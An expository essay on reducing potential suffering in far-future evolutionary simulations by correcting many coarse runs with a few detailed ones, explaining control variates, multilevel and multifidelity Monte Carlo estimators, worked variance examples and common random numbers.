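# Calibrating coarse evolutionary simulations with a few detailed lives

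## Why simulate evolution in detail, and who might suffer

An evolutionary simulation is a computer program in which organisms reproduce, pass on their traits with small random changes, and compete, so that something like natural selection takes place. Researchers already run simple ones, such as Avida and Tierra, in which short pieces of code copy themselves with mutations and compete for computing resources. A civilization with vastly more computing power could simulate whole animals, including their nervous systems, over hundreds of millions of years. Some of those animals might be sentient, or able to have experiences that feel good or bad, and the program would then create suffering on the scale of natural history. The civilization might reduce this suffering by running most of its simulations in a simplified form, in which the animals probably feel nothing, and using statistics from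 a few full simulations to estimate how wrong the simplified ones are.

### What repeated evolution could teach

Earth provides one example of evolution leading to a technological species, and it is a poor guide to what usually happens. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that any civilization will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, whether this happens on most planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. To learn what evolution tends to do, a civilization has to find other examples or make them.

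Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay on how space colonization could multiply suffering, suggests that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might simulate evolution on many sorts of planet to learn which kinds of extraterrestrials exist and how common each kind is. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, suggests that it could also prepare for possible trade or war with a rival from another star by learning which values evolution tends to give intelligent species. Drescher adds that this knowledge could matter even for civilizations too far away ever to exchange a signal. Some decision theorists believe that agents can cooperate even then, each by reasoning about what the other would do, and this requires some idea of who the others are. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* (s-risks are risks of suffering on a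 cosmic scale), similarly suggests that a civilization might want to foresee harmful encounters and avoid them.

In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Bradford Saad (2023) suggests a different use for simulations, which is to test an argument that casts doubt on our moral beliefs. Some philosophers argue that evolution shaped these beliefs without regard to their truth, so if there are objective moral facts, we could only have hit on them by luck. One version of the argument assumes that a slightly different evolutionary past would have left us with different moral beliefs, which nobody can check from a single past. Saad suggests letting simulated human-like creatures evolve under a range of conditions and comparing their moral beliefs. Widespread differences would support the argument, and rare ones would undermine it. If beliefs about duties varied while beliefs about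 good consequences held steady, only the beliefs about duties would come under suspicion. Saad admits that the test has limits. Another version holds that we would have the same moral beliefs even if the moral facts were different, and it is hard to see how any simulation could bear on that.

Saad also proposes simulations to study why we see no other civilizations. If simulated life nearly always stalls before it reaches intelligence, we have probably already passed the main obstacle, which would be good news for our own prospects. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) presents replaying cosmic evolution, in our universe and in other possible ones, as a challenge for science in the far future.

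Saad doubts that a superintelligence could work all this out without simulating anything. Its computing power would still be finite, and it could not predict a society or a climate exactly from basic physics, so approximate simulation may well be among its tools. That seems right for evolution too, where small early accidents can greatly change what happens later.

### The size of one history

Here, a history means one complete simulated course of evolution. Drescher estimates the computation needed for a history that covers the last 500 million years. Just under 10³⁷ neurons have existed in that time, most of them in arthropods and nematodes, which are tiny roundworms. Drescher takes the average animal to live about 10⁴ seconds, a little under three hours, because so many die almost immediately. Multiplying the number of neurons by this lifespan gives about 10⁴¹ neuron-seconds. Drescher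 assumes the neurons are simulated with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a standard and fairly detailed description of a neuron's electrical behaviour, which take about 10⁷ arithmetic operations per neuron per second. One history therefore takes about 10⁴⁸ operations.

A three-hour lifespan looks very short, even for a roundworm, but it matters little because Drescher reaches the same total without it, using the roughly 10²⁵ neurons alive at any moment and the 1.6 × 10¹⁶ seconds in 500 million years. The number of operations needed per neuron is less certain. Shulman and Bostrom put a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron at 1.2 million operations per second, about an eighth of Drescher's figure, although both estimates draw on the same 2008 report on brain emulation. They add that the simplest neuron models need only about a thousand operations per second, while more elaborate ones need thousands of times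 more than Hodgkin-Huxley. They estimate that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second.

Drescher's 10⁴⁸ operations would be feasible for a civilization that has surrounded its star with solar collectors. Drescher supposes that such a civilization could perform 10⁴² operations per second, which would finish one history in about three weeks and a million histories in about 50,000 years. But simulating every molecule would take some 30 million years per history.

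Shulman and Bostrom asked whether engineers could evolve an AI this way, and thought that avoiding evolution's waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude. A civilization that wants to know what evolution usually produces can cut less of this waste, because the arms races between parasites and immune systems and the long stretches without progress are part of what it wants to study.

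For welfare, the more informative unit is the organism-second, meaning one organism alive for one second. About 10²² animals are alive at any moment, so Drescher estimates roughly 10³⁸ organism-seconds of potential experience per history. As an illustration, dividing that by the three-hour lifespan gives about 10³⁴ separate lives. Drescher calls this the high end. A simulator interested only in the values of one civilization could simulate a few thousand people and their forebears in detail and fill in the rest with little computation, though Drescher thinks such shortcuts defeat the purpose when evolution itself is the subject.

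A civilization would need to simulate many histories, because chance plays such a large part in evolution. Genes spread or vanish by luck, asteroids strike, and an innovation such as the eye or language may depend on a rare sequence of events. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life, with a different outcome each time. A civilization that saw cooperation flourish in a single history could not tell whether evolution favours cooperation or that history was a fluke. Drescher's million histories would contain 10⁴⁴ organism-seconds, as much as the Earth's present animal life would accumulate in 500 trillion years.

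### Whether the lives would be bad

The case for expecting mostly suffering starts from how many animals die young. Many species produce hundreds or even millions of offspring. *Natural and artificial selection and suffering and well-being* notes that parents in a stable population only replace themselves on average, so most offspring die from accidents, starvation or disease before they reproduce. If a short life that ends in starvation or being eaten contains more pain than pleasure, then most lives are bad. Tomasik expects simulations of nature to be full of copies of such lives too.

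Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, dispute the inference that if many lives are bad, there is more suffering than pleasure overall. Predators often kill quickly, shock may dull pain, and young animals may feel less than adults do. They add that the lives that go well can be long. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Oscar Horta, is an Atlantic cod that lays two million eggs, of which two become adults. If a tenth of the eggs hatch, and each hatchling has a tenth of an adult's sentience and suffers for 10 seconds before it dies, the total is 200,000 seconds of extreme suffering, or 2.3 days. The two survivors live 16 years each. Even if their pleasure is only a thousandth as intense as that suffering, Browning and Veit conclude that it outweighs the suffering more than eight times over.

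Their own figures give a factor of about five, which doesn't change the direction of the result. But suffering would come out ahead if each hatchling suffered for, say, a minute instead of 10 seconds, and nobody knows which number is closer to the truth. Cod are also not typical of the animals in Drescher's count, most of which have far shorter adult lives and far fewer young.

Theory has not settled whether suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature either. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a model in 1995 which implied that it should. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in the model, and the corrected version leaves the question open. One reason is that producing feelings presumably uses some of an animal's resources. If nearly every animal is going to fail anyway, intense suffering at the moment of failure uses a lot of resources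 for little benefit, so selection might make it milder.

Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, replies that this may hold for adult mayflies, which live a day or two and gain little from keeping a leg uninjured, but not for sea turtles. Most baby turtles die early, but the survivors need their limbs for decades and benefit from pain that teaches them to take care. There is no selection pressure to delay that pain until the dangerous stage has passed. Gloor adds that hunger cannot fade just because it is common, since an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food.

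The balance of good and bad in nature remains unknown, but the case for sparing simulated animals does not depend on it. An evolutionary history with slightly more pleasure than pain could still contain an immense amount of pain, and on many moral views that would be reason enough to look for a way to learn the same thing with less suffering.

### Whether anything in a simulation would feel

The concern about suffering assumes that simulated animals feel something, and philosophers disagree about whether they do. *Sims and Vulnerability* quotes an argument that they might. Neuroscientists generally take consciousness to be a product or property of the brain. Brain cells obey the laws of physics, so mathematics can describe them to any desired precision, and a computer can solve the equations. The conclusion is that we must take seriously the possibility that a computer simulation of a brain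 is conscious.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that a simulated brain could be conscious. On its account, a system is conscious if its physical workings really have the right causal organization, which includes responding in the right ways when something interferes with its parts. A program may or may not have that organization, so calling it a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious. A common objection is that a simulated brain can't feel anything, just as a simulated storm can't make anyone wet. The paper accepts that a written description of a brain is not conscious, and neither is a film of one or a lookup table that an observer has chosen to read as a mind, but it denies that the same holds for all simulations. Someone who believes that only living tissue can feel will reject this account, and no experiment now available could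 settle the disagreement.

Simulated evolution involves a second, more basic uncertainty, because nobody is sure that even a real roundworm feels anything. But on almost any view that allows for feeling inside a computer, feeling is more likely in a neuron-by-neuron copy of an animal than in a list of survival rates. A plan to replace the copies with lists depends only on that difference in likelihood, so it doesn't require solving the problem of consciousness.

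The detail that creates the moral risk may also make a simulation informative. DiGiovanni observes that highly detailed simulations could forecast better than coarse ones but might also create sentient beings by representing a world faithfully. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, similarly warns that a sufficiently advanced model of a person may itself be a person.

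Saad is one of the few authors to estimate how likely people are to run large simulations with conscious minds. The estimates cover simulations, built for any purpose, that model at least tens of thousands of interacting minds. Saad gives about a 60% probability that such simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, provided that nothing halts technological progress in the next century. If they do, Saad gives about a 40% chance that people will run at least thousands of them without realizing that the minds are conscious, and about a 60% chance that people will do so knowingly. These chances overlap because both could happen. The chance that nobody runs them on that scale is about 25%, so the figures together imply about a 45% chance (0.60 × 0.75) of large-scale use, whether knowing or not. The 40% chance of unwitting use is striking because people who do not know that their simulations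 can suffer have no reason to run fewer of them. All these estimates are one philosopher's judgement, not the output of a model, and they are not specific to simulations of evolution.

### Detailed runs, coarse runs and how to compare them

A detailed run simulates evolution in enough detail that the organisms in it might be sentient. A coarse run simulates the same process with less computation, using simpler rules or statistics in place of individual minds or organisms.

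In a detailed run, a small animal looking for food has a simulated nervous system of some thousands of neurons. Odours and hunger change how those neurons fire, their firing moves the body, and an injury triggers the same neural activity as it would in a real animal of that kind. Whether the animal finds a berry or is caught by a predator follows from what its neurons did. A coarse run has no simulated neurons, and no part of it seems able to feel pain. It uses a table, which might give an animal of this size, in this season and with this many predators about, a 97% chance of surviving the day. The program then draws a random number to decide whether the animal survives. For a large population, it can instead multiply the number of animals by 0.97.

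The table could be wrong. For example, animals with real nervous systems might learn to avoid a certain predator, but the table would leave this learning out if someone compiled it from animals that had never met that predator. Finding and correcting such errors is a statistical problem.

Suppose each history ends with a score for how readily its most intelligent species cooperates with strangers. The civilization wants to know the mean, which is the average score over all the histories the simulation could produce. The variance, which is the average squared distance of a score from the mean, measures how much scores differ between histories. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to picture because it is in the same units as the score. Let the standard deviation across detailed histories be 10 points, so that a typical history scores roughly 10 points above or below the mean.

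Nobody can run every possible history, so the civilization runs some number n of them and takes their average. The standard error measures how far such an average typically strays from the true mean through luck alone. For independent histories it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of n:

standard error = 10 / √n

The civilization needs 100 detailed histories for a standard error of 1 point, and 400 for a standard error of 0.5. As an illustration, at Drescher's figure of 10³⁸ organism-seconds per history, 100 histories would contain 10⁴⁰ organism-seconds.

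Bias is a systematic gap between a method's average result and the true value. If the coarse program always scores cooperation 5 points too low, the average of a million runs will be steady but still 5 points too low. More runs shrink the standard error but don't change the bias.

Correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how closely two sets of results vary together. Here the results come from pairs of runs, one detailed and one coarse, with the same starting conditions and, as far as possible, the same random events, such as an asteroid strike in the same year. The correlation is positive if the coarse scores tend to be high when the detailed ones are, and it reaches 1 when the points fall on a perfect rising line. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relation. At 0.95, a straight-line prediction from the coarse score accounts for about 90% of the variance in the detailed scores (0.95²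 ≈ 0.90). A high correlation does not rule out bias, since a coarse program whose scores are always exactly 5 points too low still has a correlation of 1 with the detailed one.

The proposal is to run many coarse histories, which take little computation and probably hurt no one, and base most of the answer on their average. For a small random sample of those histories, the civilization also runs the detailed partner. The differences within the pairs give an estimate of the coarse program's bias, and the civilization corrects the coarse average by that amount. If the coarse and detailed results are highly correlated, the differences vary little from pair to pair, so a few pairs are enough to estimate the correction precisely. Statisticians call a plan that combines runs at different levels of detail to answer one question a multifidelity design. Engineers developed such designs to save computing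 time, but the civilization would use one to reduce suffering.

The proposal connects two literatures that have developed separately, and no author appears to have made this connection before. On the computing side, *Path Towards Multilevel Evolution of Robots* (2020) proposes to evolve robot parts in several simulators and to reduce the computing load with surrogate models, which are statistical approximations of a simulator. It warns that the simulators need tuning so that none of them systematically reports a higher or lower fitness for the same part, which is a small-scale version of the bias problem. Simulated robot joints cannot suffer, so the question of welfare does not come up. On the ethical side, *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) suggests that a benevolent AI could re-create the past and switch off its inhabitants' experience whenever their pain passed a certain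 threshold, leaving them with false memories of it. That would spare them the worst moments, but nobody knows whether experience can be removed while everything else carries on as before. Sampling only requires the civilization to run the detailed program less often.

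## Correcting many coarse runs with a few detailed ones

Suppose the civilization runs the coarse program for m histories, then picks n of them at random to run again in full detail. It has three averages: the mean score of the n detailed runs, the mean score of the coarse runs of the same n histories, and the mean score of all m coarse runs. The detailed mean alone would be an unbiased estimate, but because n is small, the chosen histories may be unusual. Comparing the two coarse means can show how unusual they are.

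### The two-level estimator

Take four histories as an illustration, with scores for cooperation from both programs.

| History | Detailed score | Coarse score | Detailed minus coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 38 | −3 |
| B | 42 | 41 | +1 |
| C | 51 | 58 | −7 |
| D | 60 | 63 | −3 |
| Mean | 47 | 50 | −3 |

Suppose the mean over all the coarse runs, perhaps a thousand, is 52. The four histories averaged 2 points below that in the coarse program, so they probably scored below average in the detailed program too. The civilization therefore raises its detailed mean by 2 points, from 47 to 49.

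The general rule is

estimate = detailed mean + λ × (mean of all m coarse runs − mean of the n paired coarse runs)

where λ (lambda) sets how much of the coarse gap to pass on to the detailed mean. With λ = 1 the sum is 47 + (52 − 50) = 49. With λ = 0 the coarse runs have no influence and the answer stays at 47, and λ = 0.8 gives 48.6.

When λ = 1, the civilization can get the same answer by starting from the coarse runs' average, which is 52. Judging by the pairs, the coarse program scores 3 points too high, so the corrected average is 52 − 3 = 49. This is the bias correction described earlier. A few pairs can be enough because the differences within pairs vary less than the detailed scores do. In the table, the differences range over 8 points and the detailed scores over 25.

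Statisticians call the coarse score a control variate, a second quantity that varies along with the one they want and helps cancel its random error. The classical version, which Giles (2013) takes as a starting point in *Multilevel Monte Carlo methods*, assumes that the control variate's mean is already known. The civilization doesn't know the mean of its coarse evolutionary program in advance and has to estimate it too. *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* (2026) points out that this adds some variance. The same paper stresses that the two models have to share randomly drawn inputs, as paired runs do, because otherwise the coarse scores would not help show whether the detailed sample's average was too high or too low.

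### Why a bad coarse model adds no bias

If the civilization repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh histories, the detailed means would average out to the detailed program's true mean, because each comes from a random sample. The mean of all m coarse runs and the mean of the n paired coarse runs would both average out to the coarse program's true mean. The gap between them, multiplied by λ, would therefore average zero, so the corrected estimate would average out to the detailed program's true mean.

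This argument doesn't depend on the coarse program being accurate. If every coarse score in the table were 30 points higher, the two coarse means would be 80 and 82, and the estimate would still be 49. Even a program that printed random numbers would leave the average estimate unchanged, though it would make any single estimate less reliable. *Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimator for High-Dimensional Quantities of Interest* (Dai, Tchelepi and Tartakovsky, 2026) proves the same result for any number of coarse models and for outputs with many components.

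The argument requires the civilization to fix λ before it sees the scores and to draw the paired histories at random from the same distribution as the rest. If it ran the detailed program only on histories that looked interesting in the coarse program, the two coarse means would no longer have the same expected value, and the estimate would be biased unless it reweighted the sample.

The guarantee also applies to the detailed program, not to evolution itself. If the detailed program has no parasites, the corrected answer describes a world without parasites. Still, this is much better than relying on the coarse program alone. *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) contrasts combining the two kinds of model with the older practice of replacing the detailed model with a coarse one, which makes the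 result only as good as the coarse model. Keeping some detailed runs gives up part of the computing time saved in exchange for a guarantee that holds even when nobody knows how good the coarse model is.

### How precise the answer is

A bad coarse model costs precision, and the variance of the estimate shows how much. Let σ be the standard deviation of the detailed scores, τ that of the coarse scores and ρ the correlation within pairs. The variance has three ingredients:

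- The detailed mean has variance σ²/n.
- The gap between the two coarse means has variance τ²(1/n − 1/m). It is smaller than it would be for two separate samples because the n paired runs are among the m, and it vanishes when n = m.
- The detailed mean and the gap have covariance −ρστ(1/n − 1/m). If ρ is positive, this is negative, because a sample of high-scoring histories raises the paired coarse mean, which the gap subtracts.

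Multiplying the gap by λ and adding these up gives

variance = σ²/n + (1/n − 1/m)(λ²τ² − 2λρστ)

The last bracket is smallest when λ = ρσ/τ, which is the slope of the best straight line for predicting detailed scores from coarse ones. At that value the bracket equals −ρ²σ², and the variance becomes

variance = σ² [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/m]

The formula splits the variance that luck causes in a detailed history into two parts. A share ρ² comes from luck that also affects the coarse program, such as an asteroid strike that sets both versions back, and the m coarse runs average it out. The remaining 1 − ρ² comes from luck that affects only the detailed program, and only additional detailed runs can reduce it.

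In the running example σ is 10, ρ is 0.95 and the civilization wants a standard error of 1, which is also a variance of 1. Since ρ² is 0.9025, the requirement is

9.75/n + 90.25/m = 1

With unlimited coarse runs, the second term disappears and n is 9.75, so about 10 detailed runs replace 100. If the number of coarse runs is finite, 10 detailed runs need 3,610 coarse ones and 12 need 482, so going from 12 detailed runs to 10 takes 3,128 more coarse runs. The best combination depends on how much computation each kind of run takes.

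The saving is very sensitive to the correlation. The formula gives these numbers for the same target, again with unlimited coarse runs and the best λ.

| Correlation ρ | Detailed runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2 |

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of detailed runs needed by only a quarter. Most of the benefit comes from correlations above 0.9. The sign of the correlation doesn't matter, since a coarse program whose scores reliably fell when the detailed scores rose would be just as useful with a negative λ.

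The choice of λ also matters. Suppose the coarse scores correlate at 0.95 with the detailed ones but spread twice as widely, with a standard deviation of 20. With λ = 1 and unlimited coarse runs, the variance is (100 + 400 − 380)/n, or 120/n. This is worse than the 100/n the civilization would get by ignoring the coarse runs, because the correction overshoots. With the best value, λ = 0.475, the variance falls to 9.75/n.

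### More than two levels

A civilization could build programs between the two extremes. Level 0 might track whole populations with survival tables, level 1 might follow individual animals that obey simple rules, and level 2 might simulate their neurons. If the true means of the three programs were 52, 48 and 49, then

49 = 52 + (48 − 52) + (49 − 48)

The intermediate values cancel, as they do in any such chain. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, after the way the sections of a telescope slide into one another. Giles writes it for any number of levels, with P₀ as the coarsest result, P_L as the finest and E for the expected value:

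E[P_L] = E[P₀] + E[P₁ − P₀] + E[P₂ − P₁] + … + E[P_L − P_{L−1}]

Each piece is estimated from its own independent sample of histories. The civilization might use thousands of runs for the level 0 mean, a few hundred pairs for the difference between levels 1 and 0, and a handful of pairs for the difference between levels 2 and 1. Extra levels help when neighbouring programs agree closely, because each difference then needs few pairs. A middle level may still cause harm, though, because animals that follow simple rules are perhaps more likely to feel something than a table is, even if they are less likely to than simulated nervous systems.

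Giles developed this method, multilevel Monte Carlo, for pricing financial options. Monte Carlo methods estimate quantities by repeated random simulation. A simulated share price moves in small random steps, and each finer level uses shorter steps while following the same underlying random path. Before Giles, Stefan Heinrich used a multilevel method to estimate integrals, and Ahmed Kebaier published a two-level method for random paths in 2005.

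#### Giles's complexity theorem

Giles proved how fast the total cost grows as the permitted error shrinks. The theorem assumes that the quality and cost of the levels change at steady rates, each with its own exponent:

- **α is the rate at which bias shrinks.** The average result at level ℓ differs from the true value by at most a constant times 2^(−αℓ).
- **β is the rate at which neighbouring levels come to agree.** The variance of the difference within one pair is at most a constant times 2^(−βℓ).
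- **γ is the rate at which cost rises.** One pair costs at most a constant times 2^(γℓ).

The theorem also requires α to be at least half the smaller of β and γ. Then, for any target error ε below 1/e (about 0.37), there is a choice of levels and sample sizes whose root-mean-square error, counting both bias and luck, is below ε. Its expected cost is at most a constant times

- ε⁻² if β > γ
- ε⁻² (log ε)² if β = γ
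- ε^(−2−(γ−β)/α) if β < γ

When β is larger than γ, differences between levels shrink faster than computing time per run grows, so the coarsest levels take up most of the total computing time. Halving the error then quadruples that total, as it would if every run were quick. The finest levels take up most of the time when β is smaller than γ, and the time is spread about evenly across levels when the two are equal.

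*An introduction to Multilevel Monte Carlo methods* (Giles, 2023) gives the example of a physical equation solved on a three-dimensional grid with uncertain boundary conditions. Each time the grid spacing halves, the error falls to a quarter, the variance of the correction falls to a sixteenth and the amount of computation rises eightfold, so α = 2, β = 4 and γ = 3. For a target error ε, the computation grows as ε⁻² with the multilevel method, compared with ε^(−7/2) for ordinary Monte Carlo on a fine grid. Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as much computation instead of about 11 times.

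#### Why evolution may have no such rates

Engineers can halve a grid spacing as often as they like, with much the same effect each time. But replacing a survival table with a nervous system happens only once, and it changes what kind of thing the program represents. The results of the previous step, from populations to individuals, are little help in predicting what will happen. Adding neurons might barely alter the results, or it might introduce learning and change them more than all the earlier refinements combined.

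Peherstorfer and colleagues point out that rates can be too crude a description for a mixed collection of models, which researchers often inherit and cannot generate on demand by adjusting one parameter. *Multi-fidelity methods for kinetic models of epidemic dynamics with uncertain contact structure* (2026) provides an example closer to biology. Its most accurate model follows how numbers of social contacts are distributed across a population, whereas its faster models follow only averages. Changing the grid spacing cannot turn one kind of model into the other because they describe different things.

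Even when the levels of detail form a regular sequence, the variance of the corrections falls more slowly for some outcomes than for others. Giles discusses the digital option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if a share price ends above some threshold and nothing otherwise. A coarse and a fine price path can stay close together and still end on opposite sides of the threshold. With a standard simulation scheme, halving the time step halves the variance of the correction for a smooth payoff, but reduces it by only about 29% for a digital option. Many questions about evolution have this all-or-nothing form, such as whether a technological species ever appears.

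The estimator works without rates. The telescoping sum holds for any list of programs, and if the finest program is the one whose mean the civilization wants, there is no further bias to reduce. Giles notes that the levels need not follow a geometric pattern, as long as each is more accurate and takes more computation than the last, and the differences between neighbouring levels shrink. The civilization would have to measure those differences for its own programs, and could not use the theorem to predict how much computation an untried level would take.

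### Multilevel and multifidelity Monte Carlo

Multifidelity Monte Carlo is a related method for models that are not successive refinements of one another. *Multi-fidelity and multi-level Monte Carlo methods for kinetic models of traffic flow* (2025) identifies two main differences from multilevel Monte Carlo. The multilevel method typically refines one model step by step and sets λ = 1, while the multifidelity method accepts other kinds of simplified models and chooses a λ close to the best value for each. Giles explains that λ = 1 makes sense when neighbouring levels give nearly the same result. A survival table and a simulated brain may well not, and λ = 1 can then work poorly, as it does for the coarse program whose scores spread twice as widely.

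The multilevel method usually draws fresh histories for each correction, while the multifidelity method described by Dai and colleagues uses one common pool. The detailed program runs on the first few histories in the pool, a good coarse program runs on those and many more, and a program that needs even less computing runs on all of them. Each coarse program i contributes one correction, with its coefficient set by the two-level rule as ρᵢσ/τᵢ, where ρᵢ is its correlation with the detailed program and τᵢ is the standard deviation of its scores.

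The programs can be of any type. One might be a population model, another a statistical formula fitted to earlier detailed runs. But adding more doesn't always help. Peherstorfer and colleagues show that a coarse model's value depends on which other models are in use. A second population model that accounts for the same random variation as the first adds little unless it takes much less computing time.

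Multilevel and multifidelity methods are not very different. In *Multi-Level Multi-Fidelity Methods for Path Integral and Safe Control*, Wang, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) write both estimators in the same notation and combine them, so that levels can differ in their time steps, in what they represent, or in both. The combined estimate is unbiased for any fixed coefficients on the coarser levels, as long as the detailed program's coefficient is 1. For simulated evolution, the multifidelity method looks like the natural choice, perhaps with multilevel refinement inside one of the coarse programs.

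### Fitting λ on ten pairs

The best λ depends on ρ, σ and τ, which the civilization doesn't know in advance. It can estimate λ from the pairs by fitting a straight line to detailed scores plotted against coarse ones and taking the slope. With only ten pairs, error in that estimate makes the correction less accurate than it would be with the best λ.

One drawback of using the same ten histories to estimate both λ and the gap it multiplies is a small bias. If unusual histories tend to push both in the same direction, their product no longer averages zero, even though the gap alone does. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) study this bias in *No Free Lunch* for prediction-powered inference, which combines a few expensive measurements with many machine predictions and has the same structure as the two-level estimator. The bias is of order 1/n, so doubling the number of pairs roughly halves it. It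 disappears if the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), because errors in the slope are then unrelated to errors in the means.

The other part is extra variance. An error in the slope does more damage the further the ten coarse partners' mean lies from the overall coarse mean. For normally distributed scores and unlimited coarse runs, averaging over all the samples that could have come up multiplies the variance by

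1 + 1/(n − 3) = (n − 2)/(n − 3)

For ten pairs the factor is 8/7, so in the running example the variance rises from 0.975 to about 1.11 and the standard error from 0.99 to 1.06. An eleventh detailed run brings the standard error back to 1. The added variance is small compared with the benefit at a correlation of 0.95, but it can exceed the benefit when the correlation is weak. Mani and colleagues show that for normal data a fitted λ helps only if ρ is above 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.35 for ten pairs. Below that threshold, the civilization would do better to ignore the coarse runs.

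The method of calculating the slope matters a good deal. The ordinary slope divides the covariance of the ten pairs by the variance of the same ten coarse scores. Mani and colleagues analyse a version that divides by the true coarse variance instead, which a huge coarse sample reveals almost exactly. This version has the same threshold of 0.35, but it does much worse at high correlations because it loses a benefit of the ordinary slope, in which errors in the covariance and the sample variance largely cancel. For normally distributed scores, the variance in the running example is about 3.1 instead of 1.11, so the civilization would lose most of the benefit that the corrected estimate gets from the tenth pair and several others.

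To remove the bias, the civilization could split its pairs into two groups of five, fit λ on each group, apply it to the other and average the two answers. But each λ would then be fitted to only five points, and in the version that Mani and colleagues analyse, the threshold for any benefit rises to about 0.58. They also find that without splitting, the usual formulas tend to understate the remaining error, so the civilization might be overconfident.

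Or it could set λ = 1 in advance instead of fitting it. If the coarse and detailed scores have the same standard deviation, this gives no bias and a variance of 1.00 with ten pairs, lower than the 1.11 from a fitted slope. The risk is that the coarse scores spread much more widely or narrowly than expected. Ten pairs can reveal a gross mismatch, although changing λ in response is a kind of fitting.

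The problem grows when a history has many outcomes, such as cooperation, aggression and lifespan, and the civilization wants to use every coarse outcome to correct every detailed one. Dai and colleagues tried this on simulated gas spreading through an underground aquifer, with 900 outputs per run and 25 or 50 trial pairs for estimating the coefficients. With 25 pairs, a single coefficient for all outputs reduced the mean squared error by 16%, and one coefficient per output reduced it by 26%. The full set of cross-corrections should have been best in theory, but it made the error 13% larger than using no coarse runs, and about 86 times larger with a weaker safeguard against overfitting.

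Dai and colleagues also compared discarding the trial pairs after fitting, which prevents bias, with including them in the final estimate. Including them lowered the error in 34 of 36 comparisons, by 38 to 52% in most cases where the trial pairs had used half the computing budget, so the added bias was worth accepting. A civilization worried about suffering would have another reason to keep its trial pairs, since the animals in a discarded detailed history would have suffered for very little.

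### What the method has saved in practice

Cosmologists already use control variates in a setting much like this one. They simulate many universes, each with its own random starting conditions, to learn how much a measurement of galaxy clustering varies by chance. A precise answer can take thousands or tens of thousands of simulations.

Hadzhiyska and White (2026), in *Fewer simulations, sharper covariances*, paired each target simulation with a much simpler calculation, the Zeldovich approximation, started from the same random field. The approximation moves matter along straight lines set by the starting conditions. Another 10,000 runs of it supplied the overall coarse result. On the largest scales, the method reduced the variance of the estimates about tenfold, so roughly 1,000 pairs were as informative as 10,000 ordinary simulations. On smaller scales, where the approximation is less accurate,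 the gain was typically a factor of two to three. By the formula above, a tenfold reduction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, the value in the running example.

The target simulations in this test were fast stand-ins for the full gravitational simulations that a real survey would use. Hadzhiyska and White needed 10,000 stand-ins as a reference, and running that many full simulations would have taken far too much computation. The stand-ins also took their large-scale motions from the Zeldovich approximation, which made close agreement easier to achieve. Hadzhiyska and White argue that the correlation resembles the one found for more realistic simulated galaxies, so similar savings are plausible there, but the tenfold figure comes from the stand-ins.

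*High-Precision Galaxy Clustering Predictions from Small-Volume Hydrodynamical Simulations via Control Variates* (2024) uses simulations of gravity alone to correct simulations that also include gas and star formation. The gravity-only simulations contain the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form, but they can predict only the average number of galaxies in each clump, which limits how closely their results correlate with those of the full simulations. A survival table has the same weakness, because it gives the chance that an animal lives through the day but not which animals do.

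The experiments by Dai and colleagues also show that the gain depends heavily on the quality of the coarse model. For a temperature field, the simplified model needed 1/140 of the original's computing time and had a squared correlation with it above 0.99. The mean squared error fell by a factor of 16 to 27 for the same total computing time. The gas simulation gained far less from a coarse grid that still needed about a fifth of the computing time and blurred the moving edge of the gas. With a single coefficient, its squared correlation was 0.76, which produced the 16% improvement. Much of the computing time went to coarse runs, though. If those had taken no time and the coefficient had been known, the same correlation would have cut the error to about a quarter. A civilization that counts suffering instead of computing time may be closer to this case than any engineer, because its coarse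 runs may cause little suffering.

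## Pairing runs when evolution is unpredictable

All these savings require a high correlation between the scores in each pair, which depends on a good coarse program and on the same chance events happening in both runs. If an asteroid strikes in the detailed run but not in its coarse partner, their scores will differ however well the coarse program imitates the detailed one.

### Sharing the same luck

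Computers usually get random numbers from a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so the obvious way to pair two runs is to give them the same starting conditions and the same seed. Statisticians call this common random numbers.

In practice, a shared seed often fails to keep runs paired. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why with a tiny model of an epidemic. The program uses its first random number to decide whether person 1 catches the disease. If so, it uses the second to set that person's incubation time and the third to decide whether person 2 catches the disease. Suppose a second run has the same seed, but person 1 is vaccinated and stays healthy. The program no longer needs an incubation time, so person 2 gets the second number instead of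 the third. Everyone after person 2 also gets different numbers, for reasons unrelated to them.

In simulated evolution, the random number sequences would become misaligned almost at once. A coarse run might use one random number to decide whether an animal survives the day, while a detailed run uses thousands on the same animal, for gusts of wind and noise in its neurons. By the second animal, the two runs would be drawing unrelated random numbers despite starting from the same seed.

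Buffalo and colleagues solve this by tying each random number to an event instead of a place in the sequence. The program calculates the number from the seed and a label, which for evolution might be "rainfall, northern plain, year 3,000". Every run with that seed gets the same rainfall in that place and year, no matter how many random numbers it has already used.

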